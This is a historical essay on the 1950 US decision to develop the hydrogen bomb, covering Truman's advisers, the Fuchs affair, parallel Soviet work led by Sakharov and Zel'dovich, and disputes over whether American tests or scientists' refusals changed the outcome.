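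McMahon did not reject arms control. He urged Truman to tell the United Nations that both countries could build the Super, and to use the horror it inspired to press Moscow into accepting controls. He thought America could keep its moral standing if it offered to give the bomb up under an enforceable agreement. His own staff saw a difficulty with that order. In the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *The Hydrogen Bomb and International Control* (1950), they observed that if it is easier to ban a weapon that does not yet exist, "an opportunity may now exist that will pass" once someone builds the bomb. The study also supports McMahon's worries about inspection, because small and fairly simple plants could make deuterium almost anywhere.

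### Teller on the scientist's job

Teller answered publicly in "Back to the Laboratories", an article in the March 1950 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Truman had already decided to go ahead, and Teller wanted physicists to return to weapons work. He wrote that the scientific community had been "on a honeymoon with mesons", the subatomic particles then in fashion, and that "the holiday is over" (quoted in Galison and Bernstein).

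Teller argued that scientists are not responsible for the laws of nature, and that their job is to find out how these laws operate and how they can serve human purposes. He held that it is "not the scientist's job to determine whether a hydrogen bomb should be ...", or whether and how to use it, and that those decisions belong to the American people and their elected representatives.

This argument has considerable merit. Physicists have no special authority on the morality of war, and Congress had set up the General Advisory Committee to advise on scientific and technical matters. A government also needs to know whether a weapon is possible before it sensibly decides what to do about it. Teller had written to his Los Alamos colleagues on 13 October that the laboratory must either develop the Super as soon as possible or be able to say "with reasonable confidence" that it was not feasible.

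The committee had explained, though, that only a full test could show whether a Super worked, so finding out was nearly the same as building one. Once a weapon exists, people also think of uses for it while elected leaders are still considering whether they want it. LeBaron told Manley that a weapon's existence "always brought forth new ideas as to how it could be used", and he meant this as a point in the Super's favour.

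Teller's rule would also have kept his own side from speaking. In October 1949 no elected official had yet decided, and Teller, Lawrence and Alvarez were urging the government to build the bomb while Conant urged it not to. Teller's *Should the Scientist Be King?* was later published with an introduction saying that no twentieth-century scientist was "more involved in politics" than he was. The people he wanted to leave the decision to could not easily make it, either. The Joint Chiefs wanted everything about the Super kept top secret, while McMahon, like the committee, wanted the public told.

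Teller did not make the replacement claim in 1949 or 1950, and neither did McMahon, Strauss or the Joint Chiefs. They could hardly have made it while trying to recruit particular people. McMahon hoped to have Fermi and Bethe at Los Alamos. Teller wanted physicists to believe that the outcome depended on them, and he told his colleagues in October that if America lost the race, it would make little difference whether the cause was Russian brilliance or "the exaggerated caution and thoroughness of our group".

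## Why did Truman decide to go ahead?

President Truman ordered work on the Super to continue because his advisers told him the Soviets could build one, and because the Joint Chiefs of Staff had convinced him that the United States could not let the Soviet Union be the only country to have it. Pressure from Congress and the press largely explains why he acted when he did. His order of 31 January 1950 was mainly to find out whether the bomb was possible. On 10 March he told the Atomic Energy Commission to prepare to produce materials for it in quantity. None of the officials advising him had studied whether the Soviets might agree to stop.

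### The special committee

On 18 November 1949 Truman gave the question to a committee of three: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Lilienthal. In *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history, Hewlett and Duncan take this as a sign that Truman would not accept advice against the Super without more study.

Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal met only twice, according to a 1982 article in The New York Review of Books by McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser. At the first meeting, on 22 December, Lilienthal said that the fundamental issue was international control of atomic energy. Johnson replied that the Pentagon could consider giving up the Super only if the Soviets accepted such control. He regarded the decision as a technical matter and dismissed the wider questions as "the philosophy". Acheson concluded that Johnson and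 Lilienthal should not meet again until he had gone back and forth between them and found something both could accept.

Their staffs did little better. The AEC's representatives wanted to know what the armed forces would do with a Super, but the Pentagon took the AEC's technical data and gave almost no military estimates in return. Paul Fine, an AEC analyst, compared the Super with fission bombs himself. He thought the tritium needed just for tests might require new reactors costing $150 million. Like the GAC, he found that only very large Supers would damage much more area than fission bombs made with the same resources.

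John Manley, the General Advisory Committee's secretary, had joined this staff group. In mid-December he complained to Lilienthal that nobody had settled whether the special committee was deciding to develop the Super or to build such weapons if development succeeded. Manley doubted that the country could approve development and still be free to decide against building the weapons.

### What reached the president in January

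On 13 January the Joint Chiefs completed their reply to the GAC. They opposed any renunciation of the Super but saw no need for a crash programme. They wanted to find out as soon as possible whether the weapon was feasible, and they wanted studies of how to deliver it and some planning for production. Louis Johnson sent the paper directly to Truman. By 19 January, twelve days before the special committee reported, Truman had largely made up his mind. According to Bundy, he thought the chiefs' position "made good sense" and had told Acheson that he hoped for an early report.

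The GAC had no chance to respond to the chiefs' paper. Lilienthal received it on 20 January and asked permission to show it to Oppenheimer, but three days later he learned that Truman considered it "confidential advice to the President". General Bradley had already summarized the paper at length for Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

By then the secret was getting out. Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado had mentioned the Super on a New York television programme on 1 November, but almost nobody noticed until the *Washington Post* reported it on 18 November. Truman told Senator McMahon and the Attorney General to stop the leaks. In mid-January the broadcaster Drew Pearson, the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop, and James Reston of the *New York Times* described the dispute. Truman wanted to decide before a public debate forced him to.

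Congress was also losing patience. On 9 January McMahon spent several hours reading the GAC's report and his own long letter to the president aloud to the Joint Committee. After hearing Bradley on 20 January, its members wanted to start building production plants during the feasibility tests, which was more than the Joint Chiefs had asked for. On 27 January they got the AEC's commissioners to admit that three of the five had opposed all-out development in November. Henry Smyth would now say only that he had been against going ahead "at that time". Bernard Baruch, who had presented America's 1946 plan for international control, had just publicly backed the bomb, and Harold Urey backed it in a speech that evening.

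### Kennan's paper and Arneson's

George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, wrote a paper urging restraint. In Bundy's account, he argued that it no longer made sense for the United States to plan on using atomic bombs first, now that the Soviets had them too. If Kennan was right, the United States needed only enough atomic weapons to deter or answer an atomic attack, and the case for a hydrogen bomb was much weaker.

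But Kennan did not know how many atomic bombs the country had or how powerful they were, and had never asked, so he could not say whether the existing arsenal was enough. Oppenheimer had also warned him that any arms-control plan less strict than the 1946 plan would cause too much dissent to win approval in time. Kennan's paper reached Acheson only after Truman had decided, and nobody presented the policy to the president.

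Acheson relied on a different paper, by his assistant for atomic energy, R. Gordon Arneson. Arneson reported general agreement that the AEC could find out within three years whether the Super was feasible, without seriously handicapping its other weapons work. He saw little reason to doubt that the Soviets would press ahead, and he warned that if they alone had the hydrogen bomb, it would badly damage America's "foreign policy position" as well as its military one.

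Concern about allies was part of the reason. Bradley had told Lilienthal in December that atomic weapons were the armed forces' only means of defending Western Europe. McMahon told the Joint Committee that only American nuclear superiority stopped Russia from sweeping across Western Europe. Officials who believed this had reason to fear a Soviet lead even if it never caused a war.

Arneson had no more evidence of a Soviet programme than McMahon or Strauss had offered in November. He put the burden of proof on anyone who expected Soviet restraint. Acheson did the same with Conant and Oppenheimer, who could not meet it. Bundy, who admired Oppenheimer, wrote that neither man ever produced "any solid reasons" for hoping that the Soviets would follow an American example. Since nobody in Washington knew what the Soviets were doing, the side that had to prove its case was almost bound to lose.

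### The meeting of 31 January

The special committee met for the second time on the morning of Tuesday 31 January. To save time, Acheson read out only the conclusions of Arneson's paper. Louis Johnson wanted a shorter public statement. He also wanted to delete a clause that would have committed Truman to put off any decision on producing Supers until the AEC had shown they were feasible. Acheson accepted the deletion and rewrote the statement. Lilienthal then explained why he thought they were making a mistake. Acheson found little to disagree with but said pressure from Congress ruled out delay. Johnson already had an appointment at the White House at half past twelve, so they used it to see Truman.

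Hewlett and Duncan write that the three men entered Truman's office at about 12:35, with Sidney Souers and James Lay of the National Security Council, and left before 12:45. Bundy writes that the meeting lasted seven minutes, which is consistent with those times. He also writes that Truman did not read the supporting analysis.

The best-known line from the meeting is Truman's question, "Can the Russians do it?" In the version Bundy quotes, everyone nodded and Truman replied, "In that case, we have no choice. We'll go ahead." Bundy attributes this account to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, Arneson, who published his recollections in the Foreign Service Journal (1969). Arneson attended the morning meeting, but Hewlett and Duncan do not list him among those in the president's office. Bundy thinks Arneson probably heard the story from Acheson almost immediately afterwards. The quotation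 is therefore second-hand, and more reliable for the gist than for the exact words.

Hewlett and Duncan do not include the question. In their account, Truman said that America should never use these weapons but had to make them because of Russian behaviour. When Lilienthal began to object that the announcement would confirm the belief that atomic weapons were the nation's first line of defence, Truman interrupted him. Truman said that a quiet examination of the issues would have been possible if Senator Johnson had not spoken out, but there was now so much excitement that he had no choice but to go ahead.

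Truman gave both the Russians and the publicity as reasons why he had no choice. The publicity probably affected the timing of his decision more than its direction, because he had accepted the Joint Chiefs' case by 19 January. This was after the first wave of press stories, but before Baruch's and Urey's support made headlines and the Joint Committee questioned the AEC. Barton Bernstein similarly argued in the Foreign Service Journal (1983) that, given Truman's own inclinations, the outcome was already virtually inevitable.

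Domestic politics still mattered. Critics were blaming the administration for the Communist victory in China and attacking Acheson for refusing to denounce his former colleague Alger Hiss, whom a jury had just convicted in a case about Soviet espionage. McMahon hinted that Congress would react badly if Truman held back. Bundy also argued that any president who renounced the Super and then saw the Soviets succeed would have suffered enormous political damage. That damage depended on the Soviets building one, so the claim that they would made refusal look dangerous at home as well as abroad.

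Truman reportedly asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, but the answer could not settle whether America should build one. Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth had answered yes in November and still advised against an American Super. To conclude that the United States had no choice, Truman also had to believe that the Soviets would build the bomb, and that America would be in an intolerable position if they alone had it. The Joint Chiefs had asserted both points, and nobody who described the meeting recalled anyone questioning either.

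### What the January order left open

Truman announced the decision in deliberately dull language. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said he had directed the AEC "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. The *New York Times* headline the next day said he had ordered the bomb built.

Truman's instructions were narrower than an order to build a hydrogen bomb. He told the AEC to determine whether one was technically feasible and to set the scale and pace of the work jointly with the Department of Defense. William Foster, later the acting Secretary of Defense, recalled in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that Truman also ordered simultaneous work on the ordnance and on a means of carrying the bomb. Separately, Truman asked Acheson and Louis Johnson to re-examine the country's aims in peace and war and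 its strategic plans. Their review became NSC 68, a defining policy paper of the Cold War.

In *The H-Bomb Decision: How to Decide Without Actually Choosing*, the political scientist Warner Schilling (1961) interpreted the decision as designed to close off as few options as possible. Truman had not promised to produce the Super or to use it. He could make those choices later if it worked, and would never have to make them if it proved impossible. Louis Johnson got his go-ahead and Lilienthal got a review. Johnson's deletion of the clause also fits this reading, because it left Truman free either to start production early or to wait.

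Lilienthal thought the order closed off the most important question. He told the committee that they should first examine the country's complete reliance on weapons of mass destruction as an instrument of foreign policy. He said that if they went ahead at once, they might lose the last good chance to change course.

Lilienthal was right that the order would be hard to limit. In a passage of its January report quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the special committee admitted that if a test succeeded, "the pressures to produce and stockpile such weapons" would be "greatly increased". A review that began after the go-ahead and left out the AEC's chairman was unlikely to reverse it. But Lilienthal had not said what policy he wanted instead, and Acheson could hardly take a request for more study to a president who had already decided.

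### Fuchs and the March order

Bundy judges that Klaus Fuchs's confession to spying for the Soviet Union came too late to influence Truman's decision. Fuchs, a British physicist, had worked at Los Alamos during the war and discussed ideas for a hydrogen bomb there. He confessed four days before the decision, but the AEC's commissioners didn't learn that he was a spy until 2 February.

Robert LeBaron, the Pentagon's main link with the AEC, asked two generals to assess the damage. They concluded that Fuchs's information could significantly increase Soviet capabilities, and LeBaron told Louis Johnson that the Soviets might be much closer to a hydrogen bomb than anyone had believed. On 24 February, with the support of the Joint Chiefs, Johnson asked Truman for an "all-out program".

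The generals were estimating what the Soviets could do with Fuchs's information, and they had no report that Soviet scientists were using it. On 1 March Smyth told the special committee's staff that the AEC knew of no recent intelligence that justified reconsidering the programme's scope. He added that nobody on the AEC's staff or LeBaron's committee had yet suggested how to speed it up.

Truman turned to the special committee again and accepted its second report on 10 March. He told the AEC to prepare to produce materials for hydrogen bombs, especially tritium, in quantity, approved a test of the basic principles, and made the work more urgent. Bundy calls this a secret order for an all-out effort. But the committee had told Truman that nothing could speed up the essential tests and that success was not guaranteed. If the bomb failed, the new plants could make material for fission weapons.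 (The State Department later published both of the committee's reports as documents 162 and 171 in *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*.)

In late February Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, told military visitors that scientists were less sure the hydrogen bomb would work than they had been about the atomic bomb in 1940. Igniting deuterium alone required a temperature of about 400 million degrees, hotter than an exploding atomic bomb.

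Fuchs's exposure gave Johnson a strong argument for moving faster, but the programme was already growing. At a meeting on 2 February, LeBaron said the AEC should make enough tritium to build a weapon at once if the tests succeeded. On 10 February the acting AEC chairman, Sumner Pike, told Congress that the commission was planning production beyond what the tests required. Hewlett and Duncan observe that this went slightly beyond the president's instructions. Schilling's interpretation describes the January order well, but within ten days the officials carrying it out were planning as though production would follow.

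### The approach to Moscow that nobody studied

Two AEC commissioners, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, had wanted secret talks with Moscow before any go-ahead, and Fermi and Rabi had proposed a joint pledge. By late November Strauss was urging development at the highest priority, subject only to the views of the State and Defense departments. Bundy could find no evidence that the special committee's staff had studied the pledge, that anyone had asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate, or that Acheson had ever examined it.

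*The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), published in the British weekly The Spectator four days before the decision, listed trying once more to reach an agreement with Russia among Truman's choices.

Officials had reasons to be pessimistic about negotiating with the Soviets, who had repeatedly rejected the 1946 plan. The State Department doubted that another appeal would lead to acceptable controls, and Senator William Knowland feared that Moscow would prolong negotiations to gain time. But Fermi and Rabi's pledge would not have needed the inspections on Soviet territory that Moscow had refused. Bundy suggested a version in which both governments would agree not to set off thermonuclear explosions large enough to send debris into the international atmosphere. American scientists could have continued their theoretical work under such an agreement.

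The United States could also have continued work on the bomb during the talks, which largely answers Knowland's argument. Los Alamos did not expect to test even the basic principles until the spring of 1951, so the United States could have negotiated for a year without delaying its programme much, if at all.

Bundy thought that Truman made the right decision on the evidence before him, and he did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a test ban. Stalin might also have signed one and broken it later. But Washington would have lost little by making a serious offer, and Stalin's response would have given it some direct evidence of whether he was determined to build the bomb whatever America did.

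## Would the Soviet Union have built it anyway?

The Soviet Union would probably have built a hydrogen bomb anyway, but later. Soviet physicists had been working on one for more than three years when Truman announced his decision on 31 January 1950, and one of them had already thought of a design that would work. But the Soviet leaders had not ordered anyone to build it. They gave that order less than four weeks after the announcement, largely because of it.

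The Soviet record contains some evidence for and some against the claim that a rival will build the bomb "whatever we do". Evidence that the Soviets had their own effort before 1950 supports the claim, but the "whatever we do" part is weaker if American decisions sped up that effort or American tests showed Soviet designers that a better bomb was possible.

Nobody in the West could check that record until Russian archives opened in the 1990s. Writing in The New York Review of Books in 1982, Bundy could say only that Moscow had made a parallel decision in the same months or "quite possibly even earlier". *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996) draws on the files of the Russian presidency, the atomic ministry and the weapons laboratory where Goncharov had helped to design the 1955 bomb. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian used papers released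 after his book *Stalin and the Bomb*. Goncharov was proud of the Soviet designers and keen to show how original they were, so he had little reason to invent the finding that their government waited for Truman.

### Soviet work before Truman's announcement

In September 1945 the physicist Yakov Frenkel suggested to Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet nuclear programme, that the heat of an atomic explosion could fuse hydrogen into helium. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* points out that Kurchatov already had intelligence reports of American work on the same idea, which Frenkel could not have known. Two months later an emissary of Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the programme, asked Niels Bohr in Copenhagen about an American "superbomb". Bohr replied that he thought a bomb made of some new substance was "unreal". His answer strengthened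 the case for finishing the atomic bomb first, but it did not convince Moscow that it could ignore the reports.

In December 1945 the theorist Yakov Zel'dovich reported to the programme's technical council on whether an atomic bomb could set off a cylinder of deuterium. The council approved only some measurements. In June 1946 a small group under Zel'dovich began theoretical work on the idea, which became known as the Tube and was the Soviet version of the classical Super. As at Los Alamos, the atomic bomb took priority. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, only a few Soviet physicists were working on the hydrogen bomb in 1948.

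Klaus Fuchs changed that on 13 March 1948, when he gave a Soviet agent in London a detailed description of the classical Super, with graphs and experimental data. A translation reached Stalin within six weeks. The historian Gennady Gorelik writes in *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, published in Scientific American, that the material looked so elaborate that Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive American effort.

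The Super was still a side project at Los Alamos, and the papers from Fuchs described old work, because he had left the laboratory in June 1946. Soviet leaders had inferred that the Americans had a hydrogen bomb programme from evidence of what American scientists knew. McMahon and Strauss made much the same inference about the Soviets in 1949.

On 10 June 1948 the Council of Ministers, the Soviet government, issued two orders. It told KB-11, the secret weapons laboratory at Sarov, to find out by theory and experiment whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and to finish part of the theory by 1 June 1949. It also gave the Physics Institute in Moscow 48 hours to set up a second group of theorists under Igor Tamm, and provided a room for Andrei Sakharov, a junior member of that group. Goncharov stresses that the stated aim was to test existing data, not to build a bomb. In that respect the orders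 resembled the one Truman gave more than a year and a half later.

Tamm's group was supposed to check Zel'dovich's calculations, but in September and October 1948 Sakharov thought of a different bomb, with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. Ordinary explosives squeeze the assembly, a fission explosion at the centre heats it, and neutrons from the fusion reactions then split the uranium in the surrounding layers. Sakharov called it the *Sloika*, after a layered pastry. Teller had proposed a similar design in 1946, but Sakharov arrived at it independently.

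Another member of the group, Vitaly Ginzburg, suggested using lithium-6 deuteride as the fuel. This compound is solid, so it needs no refrigeration, and its lithium turns into tritium when neutrons strike it. The bomb would therefore make much of its own tritium as it exploded. This reduced the need to produce tritium beforehand, which had made the Super look so expensive to the American advisers.

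Tamm's group worked without the spies' reports, because Beria's officials did not want to show them to "extra" people. In April 1949 the officials passed on measurements of how readily deuterium and tritium fuse, without saying where they came from. Secrecy achieved little by then, because an American journal had published similar figures twelve days earlier. In 1947 the General Advisory Committee had recommended declassifying the nuclear properties of tritium. The measurements were very good news for Ginzburg, because they showed that the reaction was many tens of times more likely than he had assumed.

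In June 1949 the physicists met at Sarov, adopted a research plan covering both the Tube and the layered bomb, and recommended going further, but Beria made no new decision. Holloway's explanation is that Beria was preoccupied with the coming atomic test. That is plausible for the summer, but Beria still made no new decision in the five months after the test succeeded. Work at lower levels kept growing, and on 2 December 1949 the head of KB-11 ordered the recruitment of more theorists for its hydrogen bomb group.

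McMahon and Strauss were right that a Soviet project existed, though they had no evidence of it. Strauss's guess that it might be "well along" was too strong, because the Soviets had a promising design on paper but no factory to make its fuel.

### The order of February 1950

Within four days of Truman's announcement, the Special Committee that ran the Soviet nuclear programme met to discuss the hydrogen bomb, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Beria asked Kurchatov and others for draft decrees as soon as the news was out, and that Stalin signed them straight away. In Holloway's paraphrase, Beria wrote in his covering letter that the enemy was going to have a new and very powerful weapon, which would be difficult and expensive to build, "but we think we need it as well because they have it".

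The main decree, dated 26 February, called for work on both designs and gave priority to the layered bomb, which was to have the force of a million tons of TNT (a megaton) and weigh no more than five tons. KB-11 was to test a model containing little tritium in June 1952 and complete the full bomb in 1954. A second decree organized tritium production, and others later that year covered lithium-6 deuteride and a special reactor.

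Stalin signed a firmer commitment to a weapon than Truman had made in January. Truman's production order, which Fuchs's exposure helped bring about, came two weeks later. Each government was responding to what it thought the other was about to do.

The sequence is good evidence that the announcement caused the order to come when it did, since Beria had sat on his physicists' recommendations for nearly eight months and then acted within days. It is much weaker evidence that the order would never have come without the announcement. By early 1950 the atomic bomb had worked, which freed scientists for the next project, and Khariton, the scientific head of KB-11, had been pressing the layered design on his superiors as "extremely ingenious". The order could easily have come a year or two later, but it seems unlikely that a government that had just spent four years of poverty and exhaustion catching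 up with America would have stayed indifferent permanently.

A decision in July 1950 supports the same conclusion. KB-11's council considered an improved fission bomb of several hundred kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), which calculations suggested the laboratory could build fairly quickly. The council concluded that this could not replace the hydrogen bomb, because fusion offered virtually unlimited energy. Unlike the American opponents of the Super, Soviet designers did not accept fission bombs as a substitute. But they already knew that America was going ahead, so the decision cannot show what they would have chosen if America had held back.

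The time Truman's announcement saved the Soviets depends partly on how much it hastened the decree to build tritium and lithium plants. Theorists could have gone on working without a decree, but nobody could have built the plants. If the plants set the pace, each year's delay in the decree would have delayed the first bomb by about a year. This is a rough guess, because the Soviets also missed their own deadlines. At the end of 1951, the government moved the test of the layered model from June 1952 to March 1953, and it took place in August 1953.

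The twelve American physicists who protested in February 1950 were therefore right to expect Truman's decision to spur the Soviets on, although they could not have known about Beria's hesitation.

### What the American tests changed

Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the approach that made very large hydrogen bombs practical. In the Teller–Ulam concept, a fission bomb sits at one end of a heavy case and a separate package of fusion fuel at the other. Radiation from the fission bomb fills the case and crushes the fuel to a very high density before the fuel burns. The United States first tested the concept on 1 November 1952, in a device called Mike that weighed about 80 tons and yielded more than ten megatons.

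A month later Beria wrote in a memorandum that the Americans appeared to have tested something of the same type as the layered bomb, and that the Soviet designers must "marshal every effort". This pushed them to work harder on the layered bomb they were already developing, but did not turn them towards a two-stage bomb. There is also little sign that it changed the date of the layered test, which came five months later than the government had already planned. Holloway adds that a memorandum to Georgy Malenkov, who became prime minister after Stalin's death in March 1953, gave no yield for Mike and left open whether it had been a thermonuclear test at all.

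On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded the layered bomb in Kazakhstan. It released about 400 kilotons, twenty times as much as the Nagasaki bomb, but was roughly the same size and small enough for an aircraft to carry. American experts have been reluctant to call it a hydrogen bomb. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) traces this reluctance partly to the politics of the 1950s, when a Soviet lead would have embarrassed people who had opposed or delayed the American programme.

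The critics had a technical point. About 80 per cent of the Soviet bomb's energy came from fission. Designers also could not keep enlarging the bomb as they could a two-stage one, because ordinary explosives cannot compress a much larger assembly well. But Mike had a similar ratio of fission to fusion, and J. Carson Mark of Los Alamos was content to call the Soviet device a hydrogen bomb.

Whether the Soviet Union would have built the hydrogen bomb anyway depends partly on whether its layered bomb counts as one. If it does, the Soviets were nine months behind Mike and had a weapon they could drop, which Mike was not. If only a two-stage bomb counts, they were three years behind, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) insists. They developed the layered bomb without needing to know that the Teller–Ulam concept existed, so an American refusal to test would have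 done little to keep them from building a single bomb that could destroy a large part of a city.

Going beyond that proved difficult. In November 1953 the government ordered a much larger layered bomb, based on a proposal that Sakharov later regretted. By mid-1954 it was clear that a version small enough to deliver could hardly exceed a megaton without a lot of costly tritium. Meanwhile, several groups of theorists had shown that the Tube would not work at all, and the programme's leaders dropped it around the turn of the year.

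Fuchs had given the Soviets the design for the Tube. Bethe predicted in 1952 that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure", and the Tube failed about three years after the Americans gave up on their own version. Yet the 1948 papers also described a way of using radiation to compress a small igniting charge, which was close to part of what Teller and Ulam later found. Zel'dovich read the papers but missed the method's significance. According to Goncharov, the Soviet designers thought that shock alone would ignite the charge, so they kept the more complicated radiation scheme as a backup and did not analyse it.

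The papers influenced Soviet policy more than Soviet physics. The government set up Tamm's group because the papers alarmed it, but the group produced the layered bomb without seeing them.

Soviet designers were considering two-stage bombs before the Mike test. Sakharov suggested using an extra plutonium charge to compress the layered bomb as early as January 1949, and a colleague, Viktor Davidenko, began urging the theorists to take two-stage bombs seriously in 1952. On 14 January 1954 Zel'dovich and Sakharov sketched one, a heavy box with an atomic bomb at one end and what looks like a layered bomb at the other. They expected hot gas from the first explosion to compress the second stage. They had not realized that radiation could do this, and they doubted their scheme would work.

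Six weeks later, on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a bomb of about 15 megatons in the Bravo test. During March and April the Soviet theorists thought of using radiation for compression. They tested the resulting bomb on 22 November 1955, dropping it from an aircraft. It released 1.6 megatons, after the designers had halved its power to protect people living nearby.

Goncharov argues that Bravo showed the Soviets that a practical design for very large bombs existed. They knew that the Tube was impossible and that a single-stage layered bomb was too limited, so they looked again at two-stage designs with more confidence. Holloway also thinks that Bravo triggered the breakthrough. Gorelik objects that no document from 1954 shows that anyone in the programme noticed how much more powerful the American bomb was.

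Goncharov's account deserves weight because he worked in Sakharov's group that spring, though he wrote it four decades later. The timing also suggests that Bravo influenced the Soviet work. But by then the Soviets had just exhausted the alternatives and already had a two-stage sketch on paper. Bravo probably saved them some time by showing them which problem was worth solving. Whether it saved months or years depends on how long they would otherwise have doubted the sketch, and there is no good way to tell.

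### The dispute over fallout

A more serious possibility is that the American tests gave away the design itself. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) argued in *The H-Bomb* that the Soviets may have worked it out from the radioactive debris of the Mike test. When fusion fuel burns at very high density, it releases many neutrons into the surrounding material. Uranium nuclei can then absorb many neutrons in quick succession and become unusually heavy isotopes or new elements. Scientists discovered two elements, einsteinium and fermium, in Mike's debris. A good chemist could measure these products and infer the compression, which Bethe called the "key to the whole business".

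Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that he thought the Soviets had probably learned from Mike in this way, and that three years was about the time they would have needed to turn the information into a bomb. He said the British had done the same with debris that the Americans had shared with them from the 1955 Soviet test. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had also written that without the American test a Soviet bomb would very probably have come "very much later". But Bethe said he could not prove that the Soviets had learned from Mike, and Hirsch and Mathews admitted that nobody knew whether the Soviets had used the evidence.

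Lars-Erik De Geer, a specialist in such debris, argued in *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb* (1991) that an analyst would need a further clue to get from the density of neutrons to the Teller–Ulam concept. The Soviet papers strengthen his argument. By January 1949 Sakharov had already thought of compressing a layered bomb with a separate atomic charge. Learning that the Americans had achieved great compression would have encouraged the Soviet designers, but until 1954 they lacked the idea of using radiation to produce it.

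The Soviet designers denied that they had got the design of the hydrogen bomb from American debris. According to the New York Times' *Spy's Role in Soviet H-Bomb Now Discounted* (1990), Hirsch said that Sakharov, when once asked about the fallout, had replied that the Soviets had not learned how to build the bomb from it, though they took great interest in it. A Russian physics journal printed a translation of the American article in 1991, hoping that the country's weapons designers would respond. Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov eventually did in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996), which rejected the claim about the debris.

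Khariton had openly acknowledged that the first Soviet atomic bomb was a copy of the American one. His denial that the hydrogen bomb was copied is therefore harder to dismiss as national pride, even though designers have an interest in claiming an invention as their own.

Better evidence comes from a secret letter of November 1955, in which Kurchatov, Khariton, the chief of the general staff and the minister for the atomic industry wrote to the Soviet leadership about the coming test of the two-stage bomb. According to Holloway, they said they did not know whether the Americans had come up with the same principle, but thought they probably had, judging by the power of the American explosions. If they had learned the principle from American fallout, they would have known that the Americans had it, and they had no reason to hide a successful analysis from their own government.

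Holloway says that by 1954 Soviet aircraft were collecting debris from the American tests, and that analysts could tell from it that the bombs were thermonuclear but did not work out the design. Wellerstein and Geist reach the same conclusion from the declassified papers and also find no sign that a spy supplied the secret. Some doubt remains because no document records how the idea arose in the spring of 1954. Lev Feoktistov, who worked under Zel'dovich, thought the idea appeared so suddenly that he suspected a hint from abroad. Gorelik suggests instead that Sakharov thought of using radiation, and that Zel'dovich then recognized the idea from papers he had read six years earlier. That would mean Fuchs's information helped a little, but Gorelik's account is a reconstruction from circumstantial evidence.

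### Would Moscow have followed an American example?

Sakharov addressed the American advisers' hopes in his memoirs, which he wrote in the 1980s, mostly while in internal exile. He thought that Stalin and Beria already understood what the bomb could do and that nothing would have dissuaded them from developing it. If America had given up or suspended its own work, he believed, they would have taken this for either a trick or stupidity and pressed on, to avoid the trap or to profit from the mistake.

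Sakharov's view that nothing could have dissuaded the Soviet leaders is the most important testimony that they would have built the hydrogen bomb anyway. He knew the people who ran the programme, and by the 1980s he had no wish to make excuses for them. But he arrived at KB-11 in March 1950, after Stalin had signed the decrees, so he was not describing a discussion he had heard. His view is also hard to reconcile with Beria's long inaction in 1949.

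Holloway sees a "very strong mimetic quality" in the Soviet programme: if the other side had a weapon, the Soviet Union had to have it too. Oppenheimer had guessed as much when he called the Soviet effort "quite imitative", and the history of the atomic bomb supports them both. In October 1941 the Soviet Union obtained a British report explaining that an atomic bomb was feasible, but did nothing with it, partly because German armies were approaching Moscow. As late as May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority, and by 1951 the nuclear programme employed more than 600,000 people.

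Stalin would not necessarily have imitated American restraint. In 1948 the United States was doing very little work on the Super, but Soviet leaders concluded from two-year-old papers that it was doing a great deal. Continuing quietly at a low level would therefore not have reassured them. A public renunciation would have been visible, but Sakharov expected Stalin to treat it as a trick.

The joint pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed relied on detecting tests, so it required less trust. But Stalin would have had to be as confident as the Americans were that he could detect a violation. In 1952 the Americans set off an explosion of more than ten megatons, and months later Soviet officials were still unsure what kind of bomb it had been.

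## Did scientists' refusals slow the American programme?

Refusals probably did little to delay the American hydrogen bomb, because nobody had a workable design until early 1951. Many physicists stayed away from Los Alamos in 1950, and the laboratory was short of senior theorists. The most likely effect was to delay the discovery that the classical Super, the design both sides had argued over in 1949, would fail.

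Teller and his allies said that reluctant scientists had delayed the American hydrogen bomb by years. In effect, they were denying that if a scientist refuses to do the work, someone else will do it with the same result.

### The charge

In 1953 Representative Sterling Cole of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked leading weapons scientists how much time the country had lost. According to Fitzpatrick's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a history of the project, Teller answered four years and five months. He counted from September 1945, when work on the bomb, he said, "was practically stopped", to February 1950. John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who had joined Teller at Los Alamos in 1950, called the American effort "shamefully inadequate".

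In testimony at Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing, printed in Time, Teller said that if men like Oppenheimer had lent the project just "moral support", and "not even their own work", Los Alamos could have kept more of its staff in 1945 and had the hydrogen bomb about four years earlier.

In a speech that Bethe describes, Strauss argued that the Soviet test of August 1953 came so early that the Soviets must have started well before the United States. This was a poor inference, because Los Alamos had started three years before the first Soviet group, and Stalin ordered a hydrogen bomb only after Truman's announcement.

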